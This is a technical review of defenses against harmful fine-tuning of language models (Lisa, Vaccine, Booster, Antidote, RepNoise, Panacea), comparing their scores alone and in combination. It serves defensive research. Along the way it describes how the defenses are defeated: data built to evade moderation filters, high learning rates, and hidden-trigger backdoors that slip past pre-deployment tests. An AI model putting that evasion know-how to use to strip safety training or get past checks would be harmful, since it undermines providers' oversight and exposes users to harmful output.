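The moderation model's error rates are the ones given earlier, with 7.71% of harmful examples missed and 3.64% of harmless ones removed. In a file of 5,000 examples of which half are harmful, those rates would leave about 193 of the 2,500 harmful examples, along with about 2,409 harmless ones. The harmful share drops from 50% to roughly 7%. The table adds the same calculation for the other shares to the measured harmful scores:

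| Harmful share before filtering | Harmful examples left | Harmful share after filtering | Neither | Lisa | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 0.9% | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 77 | 2% | 46.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| 50% | 193 | 7% | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| 80% | 308 | 24% | 45.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 386 | 100% | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 |

When half the fine-tuning examples were harmful, each defense alone lowered the score by about 5 points, and the two together lowered it by 12.5. Running the filter first helps explain the larger drop, because it leaves much cleaner data and Lisa works better when a smaller share of the data is harmful. Lisa then limits the damage from the 193 harmful examples the filter missed.

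This also means that the two defenses never faced the same input, so the formula for failure correlation doesn't apply to them.

Lisa added more protection when the filter left more harmful examples in the data. With a harmful share of 10%, about 39 harmful examples remained after filtering, and Lisa lowered the score by only 0.8 points. At 50%, it lowered the score by 7.5 points. There was probably little room for improvement at 10%, since the model had already scored 33.9 before any customer training.

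These scores can't be properly corrected for the starting level, because the researchers didn't report this comparison for a file without harmful data. Borrowing the starting levels from the Vaccine experiment would be risky, because the undefended model scored 51.6 in that experiment and 46.2 in this one at the same harmful share and file size. That difference between supposedly identical conditions is also a reason to compare scores only within one table.

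The filter may look more effective than it is because removing examples also reduces training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. At a 50% share, the filter leaves about 2,600 of the 5,000 examples, and at 100% it leaves fewer than 400. The reduced training may be why the score with the filter alone fell from 43.2 at an 80% share to 37.2 at 100%, although every remaining example was harmful. Researchers could separate the effect of less training from that of filtering out harmful data by replacing the removed examples with harmless ones, keeping every file the same length.

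### One moderation model as filter and grader

The same BeaverTails moderation model filtered the training data and graded the finished model. This is the kind of shared flaw described earlier, and here it also distorts the measurement. If the moderation model doesn't recognize a certain kind of fraud, examples of it stay in the training data, and the fine-tuned model can learn to help with it without raising the harmful score.

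This makes the filter look better than it is, but the effect on Lisa's apparent contribution is less clear. If Lisa also keeps the model from learning the unrecognized kind of fraud, the harmful score doesn't measure that benefit, so the table could even understate Lisa's contribution.

The moderation model has known weaknesses. Ji and colleagues sorted harm into 14 categories and acknowledged that these may not cover every kind. Some categories, including child abuse and animal abuse, had relatively few examples. The human labels were also uncertain, since workers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time.

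Ji and colleagues also compared the moderation model with human judges and GPT-4 on 140 harmful prompts. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more often than the moderation model did. The three judges disagreed more about poorly aligned models than about well-aligned ones, so the moderation model may be least reliable on models that harmful fine-tuning has damaged.

The training and test data also share a source. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that researchers mostly test alignment-stage defenses on familiar kinds of harmful data, often from BeaverTails, and have not systematically tested them on other kinds. Even with a perfect grader, the results would not show how the pairs perform on harmful data from other sources.

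### Filter misses when someone chooses the data

The filter's 7.71% miss rate is an average over a broad set of harmful examples. It's a sensible estimate for a customer who collected harmful data by accident and doesn't know what the filter recognizes. Even then, the missed examples aren't a random sample, because the filter is more likely to pass unusual or ambiguous ones.

The filter's average miss rate is a poor guide when a customer chooses data to get past the filter. If a file of 5,000 examples contains 500 harmful ones and the filter misses them all, its miss rate for that file is 100%. The data that reaches Lisa is then 10% harmful instead of 0.9%, and the provider has only Lisa's protection. In the experiment, Lisa alone scored 37.3, compared with 34.2 with the filter. At a 50% harmful share, losing the filter's protection would raise the score from 33.7 to 41.3. If the grader misses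 the same kinds of harmful content as the filter, the measured score could stay low anyway.

Huang and colleagues describe several such attacks in their survey. In some studies, researchers built harmful training data that got past moderation, and in others they weakened safety training with harmless examples chosen for that effect. The Lisa researchers ran a small test of the second approach, but the harmful score rose by only 0.7 points without any defense and not at all with Lisa. The attack was too weak to show whether Lisa would stop a stronger one.

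Using different moderation models for screening and testing would reduce the shared blind spot. The survey reports that data built to pass one moderation model often failed to pass another. A second model could therefore catch some of what the first one misses, until an attacker prepares for both.

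## Booster combined with Lisa

Vaccine added little resistance to harmful data once Lisa was in place. The team that developed Lisa then built another alignment-stage defense, Booster, which worked much better in combination with Lisa. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) first evaluates the defense alone. On math problems, Lisa's harmful scores were often slightly lower than Booster's, but Lisa's models solved fewer of the problems. The researchers combined the two to get low harmful scores without losing as much accuracy.

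### How Booster works

Vaccine trains the model only on safe answers. Booster also uses harmful ones. During safety training, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that such a step has little effect:

minimize over w: f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

- w is the model's weights.
- f(w) is the error on the safety data, which pairs harmful questions with safe answers.
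- h(w) is the error on a set of harmful questions with harmful answers. (In Lisa's formula, h was the error on the customer's data.)
- ∇h(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the harmful error rises fastest. Dividing it by its length, ‖∇h(w)‖, keeps only the direction.
- α is the length of the simulated step, 0.1 by default.
- λ is the strength of the penalty, 5 by default.

Subtracting the gradient moves the weights the way training on harmful data would. The expression in square brackets is how much one such step lowers the harmful error. If that amount is small, the model learns slowly from harmful data.

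Each step of safety training has four parts:

1. The algorithm calculates the gradient of the error on a batch of safety examples.
2. It calculates the gradient of the error on a batch of harmful examples.
3. It takes the simulated harmful step and calculates the harmful gradient again from there.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them, using the safety gradient plus λ times the change in the harmful gradient.

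Booster increases safety training time on Llama-2-7B from 0.54 to 1.86 hours, but the provider does this training only once.

Booster works by making the model's error on harmful answers fall more slowly during the customer's training, not by pushing the model further from those answers beforehand. Ordinary safety training raised that error from about 1.6 to 3.9, but with Booster it rose only to 1.7, so a Booster model begins the customer's training closer to harmful answers.

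The simulated step is short, and a longer one raises the harmful score. On the sentence-labeling task, the score was 8.3 at the default length of 0.1, 72.4 at a length of 0.5, and 31.8 without any simulated step. Too strong a penalty also raises the score, from 5.2 with λ at 20 to 77.2 with λ at 100. Huang and colleagues found that the best settings differ between tasks, but a provider has to choose them before any customer arrives.

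### Booster and Lisa on Llama-2-7B

The customer's task in the combination tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The standard file had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Huang and colleagues used three small open models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and tested each finished model on 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B, with the multiplicative prediction calculated from them:

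| Examples | Harmful share | Neither | Lisa | Booster | Both | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 14.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 23.2 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 32.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 40.0 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 10% | 10.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 41.6 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 58.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

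Booster and Lisa together did better than predicted in every row, though only by a tenth of a point with 500 examples. With both defenses, the score stayed between 1.4 and 2.1, while with no defense it ranged from 10.6 to 58.6.

With 2,000 examples, Booster alone lowered the harm score by about a third, from 58.6 to 38.5. Adding Booster to Lisa lowered Lisa's score by four fifths, from 9.8 to 2.0.

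A lower starting level can't be the main reason Booster and Lisa together beat the prediction, though it mostly explained a similar result for Vaccine and Lisa. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harmless math data, it scored only 2.05 with no defense, 1.38 with Booster and 0.95 with Lisa. Even a starting level of zero for the pair would explain at most about two points of difference, and the pair beat the prediction by more than four points in two of the rows.

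If all four arrangements shared a starting level, the result would be more impressive because the predicted score would be higher. With a starting level of 1, for example, the prediction for a 20% harmful share would rise from 6.4 to 6.8, further above the measured score of 1.8.

### Very low scores on Gemma and Qwen

On the other two models, the pair did worse than predicted. These scores come from the standard file:

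| Model | Neither | Lisa | Booster | Both | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.4 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

A prediction of 0.5 would require Booster and Lisa together to make the Gemma model safer than it was before the attack. Before it had seen any customer data, the model scored 1.5 after ordinary safety training and 0.7 after training with Booster. The pair left two to three times as much harm as predicted, but this comparison should not be taken at face value because the prediction was so low.

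Assuming a starting level of 1 reverses the Gemma result, because the prediction becomes 1.3, slightly above the measured 1.1. For Qwen, the same assumption gives a prediction of 1.4, which is three answers in a thousand below the measured 1.7.

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. For what appear to be identical settings on the sentence-labeling task, Huang and colleagues report a Booster score of 8.3 in one table and 4.0 in another. The pair scores well on Gemma and Qwen, but those scores don't show whether the two defenses help or hinder each other.

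### A second test on three tasks

Nguyen and colleagues later ran the same four arrangements with a harmful share of 20%, which left more harm for the second defense to remove. They used three customer tasks and averaged three runs for each score.

Nguyen and colleagues also built separate datasets for safety training, harmful fine-tuning and testing, with no examples in common. In the datasets that earlier researchers had used, including the Booster team, some examples appeared in more than one of the three. This overlap could make Booster look better than it is, since the model may have trained on examples that the attack or the test used later.

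| Model | Customer's task | Neither | Lisa | Booster | Both | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sentence labeling | 36.3 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | News sorting | 34.6 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Math | 23.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sentence labeling | 40.8 | 34.7 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | News sorting | 39.9 | 33.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
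| Gemma-2-9B | Math | 32.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Sentence labeling | 33.9 | 18.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | News sorting | 31.0 | 15.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Math | 14.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On Gemma, Booster and Lisa together reduced harm far more than predicted. In the sentence-labeling task, Lisa alone removed 15% of the harm and Booster alone removed 30%, but together they removed 90%. This is the strongest evidence so far that two defenses against harmful fine-tuning can make each other more effective.

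Booster alone did much worse on Gemma's math task than in the first study, with a score of 22.1 instead of 2.3. The harmful share was twice as high and the data was different, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

On Qwen, the pair roughly matched the prediction. Booster alone had already brought the score down to between 2 and 4, so there was little left for Lisa to reduce.

### Why the pair may do better than predicted

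Lisa may help Booster by keeping the model's weights close to the safety-trained weights. Booster's penalty only covers a short step from that starting point, so its protection should fade as training moves the weights further away. Lisa's proximal term penalizes large movements, so Booster would succeed with Lisa on long jobs where it would fail alone. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team has tested it.

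This fits the scores from the second test. Booster alone did worst on Gemma, where Booster and Lisa together beat the prediction by about 14 points on average. On Qwen, Booster alone did well, and the pair did about as well as predicted.

Separate tests of Booster also suggest that its protection is local. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. When they tuned the attacks for each model, Booster's average score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When they limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data and tuned Booster against it, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The weaker attack used less harmful data as well as fewer steps, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

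One difficulty with this explanation is that Lisa's penalty measures distance from the latest checkpoint, not from the original safety-trained weights, so the weights could still drift a long way over many cycles.

Lisa's safety phases may matter more than its penalty. Booster slows the damage from each round of customer training, so perhaps the safety phase that follows can repair all of it. Without Booster, each round might do more damage than one safety phase can undo, so the damage would build up.

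Researchers could compare these explanations by combining Booster with each half of Lisa separately, once with the penalty but no safety data, and once with the safety phases but no penalty. They would also need to measure how far the weights move from the safety-trained model. If distance is what matters, the penalty alone should preserve most of the gain, and models that have moved equally far should have similar harmful scores. If repair matters more, the safety phases alone should preserve most of the gain. Researchers would need to compare the two versions at similar accuracy, because a model that learned nothing could also have a low harmful score.

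Whichever explanation is right, the two defenses are poor backups for each other on a long fine-tuning job. With 2,000 examples, the score was 2.0 with both defenses, 9.8 with Lisa alone, and 38.5 with Booster alone. Anything that disables Lisa, including releasing the weights, therefore removes most of the protection, even though Booster remains.

### The cost in accuracy

On Llama-2-7B, fine-tune accuracy across the four harmful shares averaged 18.05% with Booster alone and 13.83% with both defenses. Adding Lisa to Booster therefore reduced the number of math problems the model solved by nearly a quarter. Accuracy averaged 15.55% with no defense and 12.00% with Lisa alone.

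The model was more accurate with Booster than with no defense. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training makes the model prone to refusing even harmless questions, and that Booster reduces this tendency.

The newer models lost much less accuracy. When Lisa was added to Booster, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.1% on Gemma and fell from 70.0% to 69.1% on Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern on the math task, where accuracy fell by about four points on Llama and less than two on Gemma, and rose slightly on Qwen. The pair's low harmful scores on Gemma and Qwen are therefore not due to the models failing to learn the task.

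### Antibody, a defense designed for both stages

If one defense can supply what another needs, a developer could design the two together. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Antibody, which has an alignment stage and a fine-tuning stage.

The alignment stage resembles Booster but adjusts the strength of the penalty at every step. The fine-tuning stage gives each customer example a weight, based on how the model rates the customer's answer against a standard refusal:

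r = log [ P(customer's answer) ÷ P(refusal) ]

weight = exp(r/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(r/τ) over all examples in the batch

P is the probability that the current model assigns to each answer, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. For a harmful question, a safe model should assign a higher probability to the refusal than to the harmful answer. The example then gets a low weight, and the model learns little from it.

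This only works while the model is still more likely to refuse than to comply. Antibody therefore adds a third component during the alignment stage, which simulates a harmful fine-tuning step and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

On Llama-2-7B and the math task, the harmful score was 23.9 with no defense. The Booster-like component lowered it to 13.0, the weights to 4.4, and the refusal training to 1.2. When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal training to Booster without the weights, the score fell from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 examples but rose from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. The refusal training thus seems useful mainly because it keeps the weights reliable.

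They then compared Antibody with Booster and Lisa. These are averages over the three customer tasks:

| Model | Harmful score, Booster and Lisa | Harmful score, Antibody | Accuracy, Booster and Lisa | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.84 | 1.32 | 62.57% | 65.24% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.67 | 0.72 | 82.98% | 82.95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.72 | 4.71 | 78.71% | 79.16% |

Antibody's harmful score was lower in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but most of the differences were small. On Llama, the average gap of 0.52 points is about four answers out of 699, and the 2.7-point gain in accuracy probably matters more to a customer.

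The exception was sentence labeling on Gemma, where Antibody scored 11.3 and the simple pair scored 4.1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the simple pair may be more robust for some models and tasks. They don't identify the cause, but a plausible one is that Antibody's weights depend on the model's own tendency to refuse. If that tendency weakens, the model learns more from the harmful examples, which weakens the tendency further. Lisa repeatedly trains on a separate set of safety data, which doesn't change when the model does.

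Fine-tuning each customer's model also takes longer with Antibody, at 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a high learning rate can still defeat the defense.

### Fixed attacks, one data source and newer models

All tests of the pair used fixed attacks, so the low scores are much weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows how the pair works than against customers who upload harmful data by accident.

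Both teams also took their safety data, harmful examples and test prompts from BeaverTails or datasets derived from it, and graded the answers with its moderation model. Booster prepares the model with harmful examples much like those in the customer's file, which may make its task easier than it would be in a real service. Nguyen and colleagues checked Antibody's weights on 100 harmful examples from another dataset, and most still got low weights. There is no similar check for Booster and Lisa.

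The models were small and are now two or more years old, and newer ones give reason for caution. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested Booster and Lisa separately on the sentence-labeling task. On Qwen-3.5-4B, Booster was worse than no defense at every harmful share they tried:

| Harmful share | Neither | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| 10% | 43.7 | 42.1 | 49.3 |
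| 25% | 51.6 | 44.7 | 60.0 |
| 50% | 54.6 | 48.9 | 66.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B with a 50% harmful share, neither defense helped much. The score was 91.0 with no defense, 89.4 with Booster and 88.7 with Lisa.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Booster. Entesari and Fazlyab started from models that already had their developers' safety training. They then ran Booster's safety training for 20 passes through the data, compared with three passes for the models without Booster. The extra passes could have damaged the original training.

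Booster and Lisa were not tested together. At a 50% harmful share on Qwen-3.5-4B, the multiplicative prediction for the pair is 59.6, which is worse than Lisa alone. If Lisa does create the conditions that Booster needs, the pair should score below 48.9.

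## Repair after fine-tuning as a third layer

Vaccine, Booster and Lisa all have to keep working during the customer's training, whereas a repair method changes the weights after training ends. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) turned to repair in *Antidote* after finding that a high learning rate could defeat all four of the earlier-stage defenses they tested, including RepNoise, a more drastic form of hardening than Vaccine.

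### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only routes around it. RepNoise tries to remove the knowledge before anyone else can train the model. It minimizes a sum of three terms:

error on harmless text + α × (distance between harmful activations and random noise) − β × (error on harmful answers)

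The first term preserves the model's ordinary skills. The second pushes the activations from harmful text toward random noise, layer by layer, so they carry less information. The third raises the error on harmful answers. The coefficients α and β set the strengths.

Most of RepNoise's protection comes from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues attacked Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7B with different amounts of harmful data and several learning rates, then graded the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, RepNoise without the noise term scored between 0.26 and 0.77, and full RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13. The removal also has to reach the early layers. The protection disappeared when the researchers froze roughly the first ten layers during RepNoise training.

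Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates with more data can defeat RepNoise, as can harmful questions from an unfamiliar dataset. It gave no protection in the Antidote tests, where the harmful score at a 10% harmful share was 79.5 with RepNoise and 79.0 with no defense. Those tests used a different safety-trained model and longer training, so they don't contradict the original result, but they show how much it depends on the conditions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that alignment-stage defenses may share a limit against adaptive attacks, since methods like Vaccine also weaken as the harmful share grows.

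### A common cause in the training settings

A high learning rate looked earlier like a plausible common cause of failure. The Antidote tests confirm it. These are harmful scores for Llama-2-7B on grade-school math with a harmful share of 20%:

| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | No defense | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
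| 100 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 73.2 | 65.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 68.8 |

At the highest learning rate, Vaccine, RepNoise and Lisa were within five points of no defense. Larger steps overwhelm the hardening and move the weights away from the safety-trained model despite Lisa's penalty.

A provider can't solve this just by requiring a low learning rate. At the lowest rate, the undefended model solved only 4.3% of the math problems, compared with 23.1% at 100 times that rate. The model defended with Lisa needed an even higher rate. It solved 13.6% at 100 times the lowest rate and 21.9% at 1,000 times, but by then its harmful score was 73.2.

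More passes through the data had a similar effect. As the number of passes increased from one to forty, Lisa's score rose from 55.4 to 75.0, while Antidote's rose only from 61.5 to 63.6.

Newer defenses have the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on Llama3-8B, the score with their own fine-tuning-stage defense rose from 8.9 to 23.3. Accuracy on the math task fell to 6.2%, which would deter an ordinary customer but not an attacker who only wants harmful answers.

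Hardened models can also fail early. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that they still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps. Likewise, in the Antidote results, neither defense lowered the harmful score with only 100 customer examples. The score was 66.4 with Vaccine, 66.5 with RepNoise and 65.5 without either.

### How Antidote and Panacea repair a model

Antidote looks for the weights that matter most when the model produces harmful answers, and deletes them:

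1. The provider runs a set of harmful questions and answers, 2,000 by default, through the fine-tuned model.
2. For each weight, it calculates an importance score, which is the size of the weight times the strength of the signal reaching it, averaged over the examples.
3. It sets the weights with the highest scores to zero.

The whole repair takes about two and a half minutes. The main choice is how many weights to remove. On the sentence-labeling task with a harmful share of 20%, the undefended model had a harmful score of 79.4 and an accuracy of 95.2%:

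| Weights removed | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6 | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6 | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9 | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0 | 80.1% |

Antidote's main results on this task match the 10% row.

The weights Antidote deletes are probably not specifically harmful ones. When Huang and colleagues calculated the importance scores from harmless examples instead, the average harmful score rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. Many of the same weights evidently score highly on harmless text too. Antidote may work largely by removing big, heavily used weights, some of which the customer's training had changed.

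The repair doesn't seem to reduce harmfulness just by degrading the model overall. On a general instruction-following task, the harmful score fell from 73.8 to 60.5, while the answer-quality score fell only from 43.3 to 41.8. The model's activations on safety examples also moved back toward those of the original safety-trained model. Math accuracy fell more, from 21.9% to 16.1%.

Panacea leaves all the weights in place and shifts them slightly. Wang and colleagues began with what they call an embarrassingly simple solution, adding purely random noise to the fine-tuned model. Random noise has an obvious drawback, because noise strong enough to disrupt harmful behavior can also disrupt the skill the customer paid for. Panacea therefore computes the shift. In simplified form, it looks for the change ε that raises the error on harmful answers the most, within a size limit ρ:

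maximize h(w + ε), for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here w is the fine-tuned weights and h is the error on harmful questions with harmful answers. For a small ρ, the solution is close to ρ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖, a short step in the direction in which the harmful error rises fastest. Booster simulates a step in the opposite direction during safety training. The calculation thus has three parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of the error on harmful examples.
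2. Scale it to the allowed size.
3. Add it to the fine-tuned weights.

A computed shift can have the same effect on harmful answers as much larger random noise, so it should preserve more of the skill the customer fine-tuned the model for.

### Vaccine, Lisa and Antidote together

A full test of three defenses needs eight arms: no defense, each defense alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Huang and colleagues measured seven of them on the sentence-labeling task, with 5,000 examples per file. The multiplicative prediction for all three is the product of the three separate scores divided by the square of the undefended score. The table gives predictions in parentheses:

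| Defenses | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Vaccine | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| Lisa | 64.8 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| Antidote | 61.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Vaccine and Lisa | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Vaccine and Antidote | 58.9 (62.0) | 62.3 (66.3) | 61.7 (65.9) |
| Lisa and Antidote | 61.1 (50.2) | 61.6 (55.5) | 60.9 (58.0) |
| All three | 63.7 (50.8) | 63.7 (57.0) | 60.6 (59.2) |

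Three layers did worse than two. Averaged over the three shares of harmful data, the score (lower is better) was 63.4 with Antidote alone, 61.0 with Vaccine added, 61.2 with Lisa added, and 62.7 with both added. Huang and colleagues playfully advise providers to use Vaccine and Antidote and leave out Lisa. That pair had the lowest average, but it was only 0.2 points below that of Lisa and Antidote.

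Part of the shortfall comes from how the prediction is calculated. The undefended model scored 52.3 even after training on harmless data, so a prediction of 50.2 for Lisa and Antidote would require the pair to make the model safer than it was to begin with. If only the points above a starting level of 53 count, the predictions for that pair become 56.7 at a 10% share, 59.7 at 20% and 61.1 at 50%. The measured scores are 4.4 points worse at 10%, 1.9 points worse at 20%, and about equal at 50%. For all three defenses combined, the same correction gives predictions of 56.9, 60.2 and 61.6, and the measured score at 10% is still 6.8 points worse.

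Chance accounts for some of this. With 1,000 test prompts and scores near 60, sampling alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about two points. Most differences among the repaired models are too small to rank them confidently.

Every combination with Antidote scored between 58.9 and 63.7, whatever defenses came before it, while the unrepaired models varied more widely, from 64.8 to 81.9. Antidote's pruning would probably have removed much of the damage that Lisa prevents.

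Vaccine shows the same pattern with Antidote as it did with Lisa. Alone it was slightly worse than no defense, but adding it to Antidote lowered the score by two or three points. Its starting level was again lower, at 44.8 compared with 52.3, so the repair may be recovering some of that initial advantage. Checking this would require a score for the pair on harmless data.

There is no score for Vaccine and Lisa together without Antidote, so we can't tell whether those two interfered with each other or whether Antidote worked less well on a model that had been through both. The earlier Vaccine and Lisa experiment can't supply that score, because its undefended score at a 10% harmful share was 51.6, not 79.0.

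A provider could also get a similar result without a second defense. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing 15% of the weights instead of 10% lowered Antidote's score to 58.9, below that of any combination, but also reduced accuracy by about two points. A fair comparison would tune the repair in every condition until accuracy was equal.

### The case for repair as a backup

The best argument for repair is that it comes after the customer's last training step, so no further customer training can weaken it. In the combination results, repair also helped more where the first layer worked poorly, which is where a backup is most useful. Adding Antidote to Lisa lowered the score by 3.7 points at a 10% harmful share, where Lisa worked fairly well, and by 11.2 points at 50%, where it didn't.

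The advantage should be greatest at high learning rates, but the combination tests didn't vary the rate. At the highest rate in the math test, the multiplicative prediction for Lisa and Antidote is 66.6, compared with 77.3 for Lisa alone. Running the combination at that rate would be a better test of a third layer than running it in settings where Lisa still works.

A repair applied after fine-tuning still depends on the training. Antidote's score rose from 53.5 to 68.8 as the learning rate increased. Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prepare for the repair.

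Repair may also miss the same harms as the earlier layers. The Antidote experiments again used BeaverTails for all their safety examples, harmful examples and test prompts, and for the grader. Training and repair used different harmful examples, but both sets reflect the same idea of harm. The choice of examples may matter little for Antidote, given how well harmless ones worked. Panacea depends on the examples more directly, since they determine the direction of the shift.

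Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how far a familiar test can flatter a defense. They tested Lisa on BeaverTails prompts and on two other sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and SorryBench:

| Test prompts | No defense | Lisa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.6 | 14.8 | 46% |
| HarmBench | 28.8 | 20.8 | 28% |
| SorryBench | 30.9 | 22.7 | 26% |

If a repair loses effectiveness on the same unfamiliar prompts as Lisa, it will add the least protection where Lisa is weakest. Researchers could check this by testing the combined defenses on prompts from a source that none of the layers used.

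### Testing before deployment

Unlike the other layers, a safety test doesn't change the model. The provider uses it only to decide whether to deploy the model. The test doesn't depend on the learning rate or on which defense failed. A provider that required a harmful score below 20 would have blocked every model in the three-defense experiment, including the one trained on harmless data. For a provider with such a test, repair mainly affects how many customers get a usable model.

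The test can miss harm that its prompts don't bring out. Liu and colleagues list attacks that plant a hidden trigger in the training data. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in a request, and ordinary test prompts almost never contain it. Repair could fail on the same model if the harmful examples it uses also lack the trigger, so a hidden trigger could make both layers fail.

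Tests can also miss rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one harmful prompt in 500 has about a 14% chance of getting through a 1,000-prompt test with no failures. At 95% confidence, a perfect result on 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to requests like those in the test.

If a provider tests a repaired model and repairs it more strongly each time it fails, the test guides the repair, so passing it is weaker evidence of how the model will respond to other prompts. Keeping a second set of prompts and a different grader for the final decision would avoid this. Filters around the deployed model can still catch some harmful answers.

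### When someone else holds the weights

This layer is absent when a model's weights are open, because anyone who fine-tunes the model can skip the repair. The attacker then has the advantage of acting last. Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise for this situation, in which the defender must finish all its work before the attacker begins.

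## Combinations that interfere or trade one kind of safety for another

In the Antidote tests, three defenses together did slightly worse than the best two, although chance could explain the difference. Other experiments show more clearly that one defense can weaken another. A combination can also improve one measure of safety while worsening another.

### VaccineBooster

Vaccine and Booster both harden a model before the customer's training, Vaccine against shifts in its activations and Booster against harmful changes to its weights. VaccineBooster, from *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, merges the two into a single training step, which updates the weights using

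g + λ(h − h′)

Here g is the gradient of the error on safety examples under Vaccine's worst-case shift, h is the gradient of the error on harmful answers, h′ is the same gradient after Booster's simulated harmful step, and λ is the strength of Booster's part.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples. All three models refused all ten test prompts before this attack. Afterward, no method was best on both measures:

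| Method | Refusal rate (higher is safer) | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

The refusal rate is the share of answers that contain a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The moderation score comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

These measures can disagree because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague or useless answer. If the tool scored every refusal as zero, the Booster model's five answers would average 0.80 and the VaccineBooster model's eight would average 0.39. The merged method would then comply more often, but its answers would be less harmful on average.

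The evidence for this trade-off is weak. With ten prompts and one run per method, the gap in refusals is five against two, and chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. A repeat run of VaccineBooster with the same settings refused four prompts instead of two, with a moderation score of 0.329. With a stronger Vaccine shift, it again refused four, and the score fell to 0.221. VaccineBooster may therefore make content safer without reducing refusals.

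Booster's part may also have been too weak to matter. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 0.001, while the original Booster experiments used 5. They didn't test a model without either defense, so their results don't measure how much protection any of the methods gave.

### Why a later defense can undo an earlier one

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, give two reasons why defenses can conflict. A later defense may override the changes an earlier one made, or it may remove a weakness the earlier one relies on.

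Watermarking can rely on the same weakness that attackers exploit. To prove ownership of an image classifier, a developer can train it to give a preset wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern. If a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers, it is probably stolen. Attackers use the same method, called a backdoor, to make a model misbehave on command, so a defense that removes backdoors can also remove the watermark.

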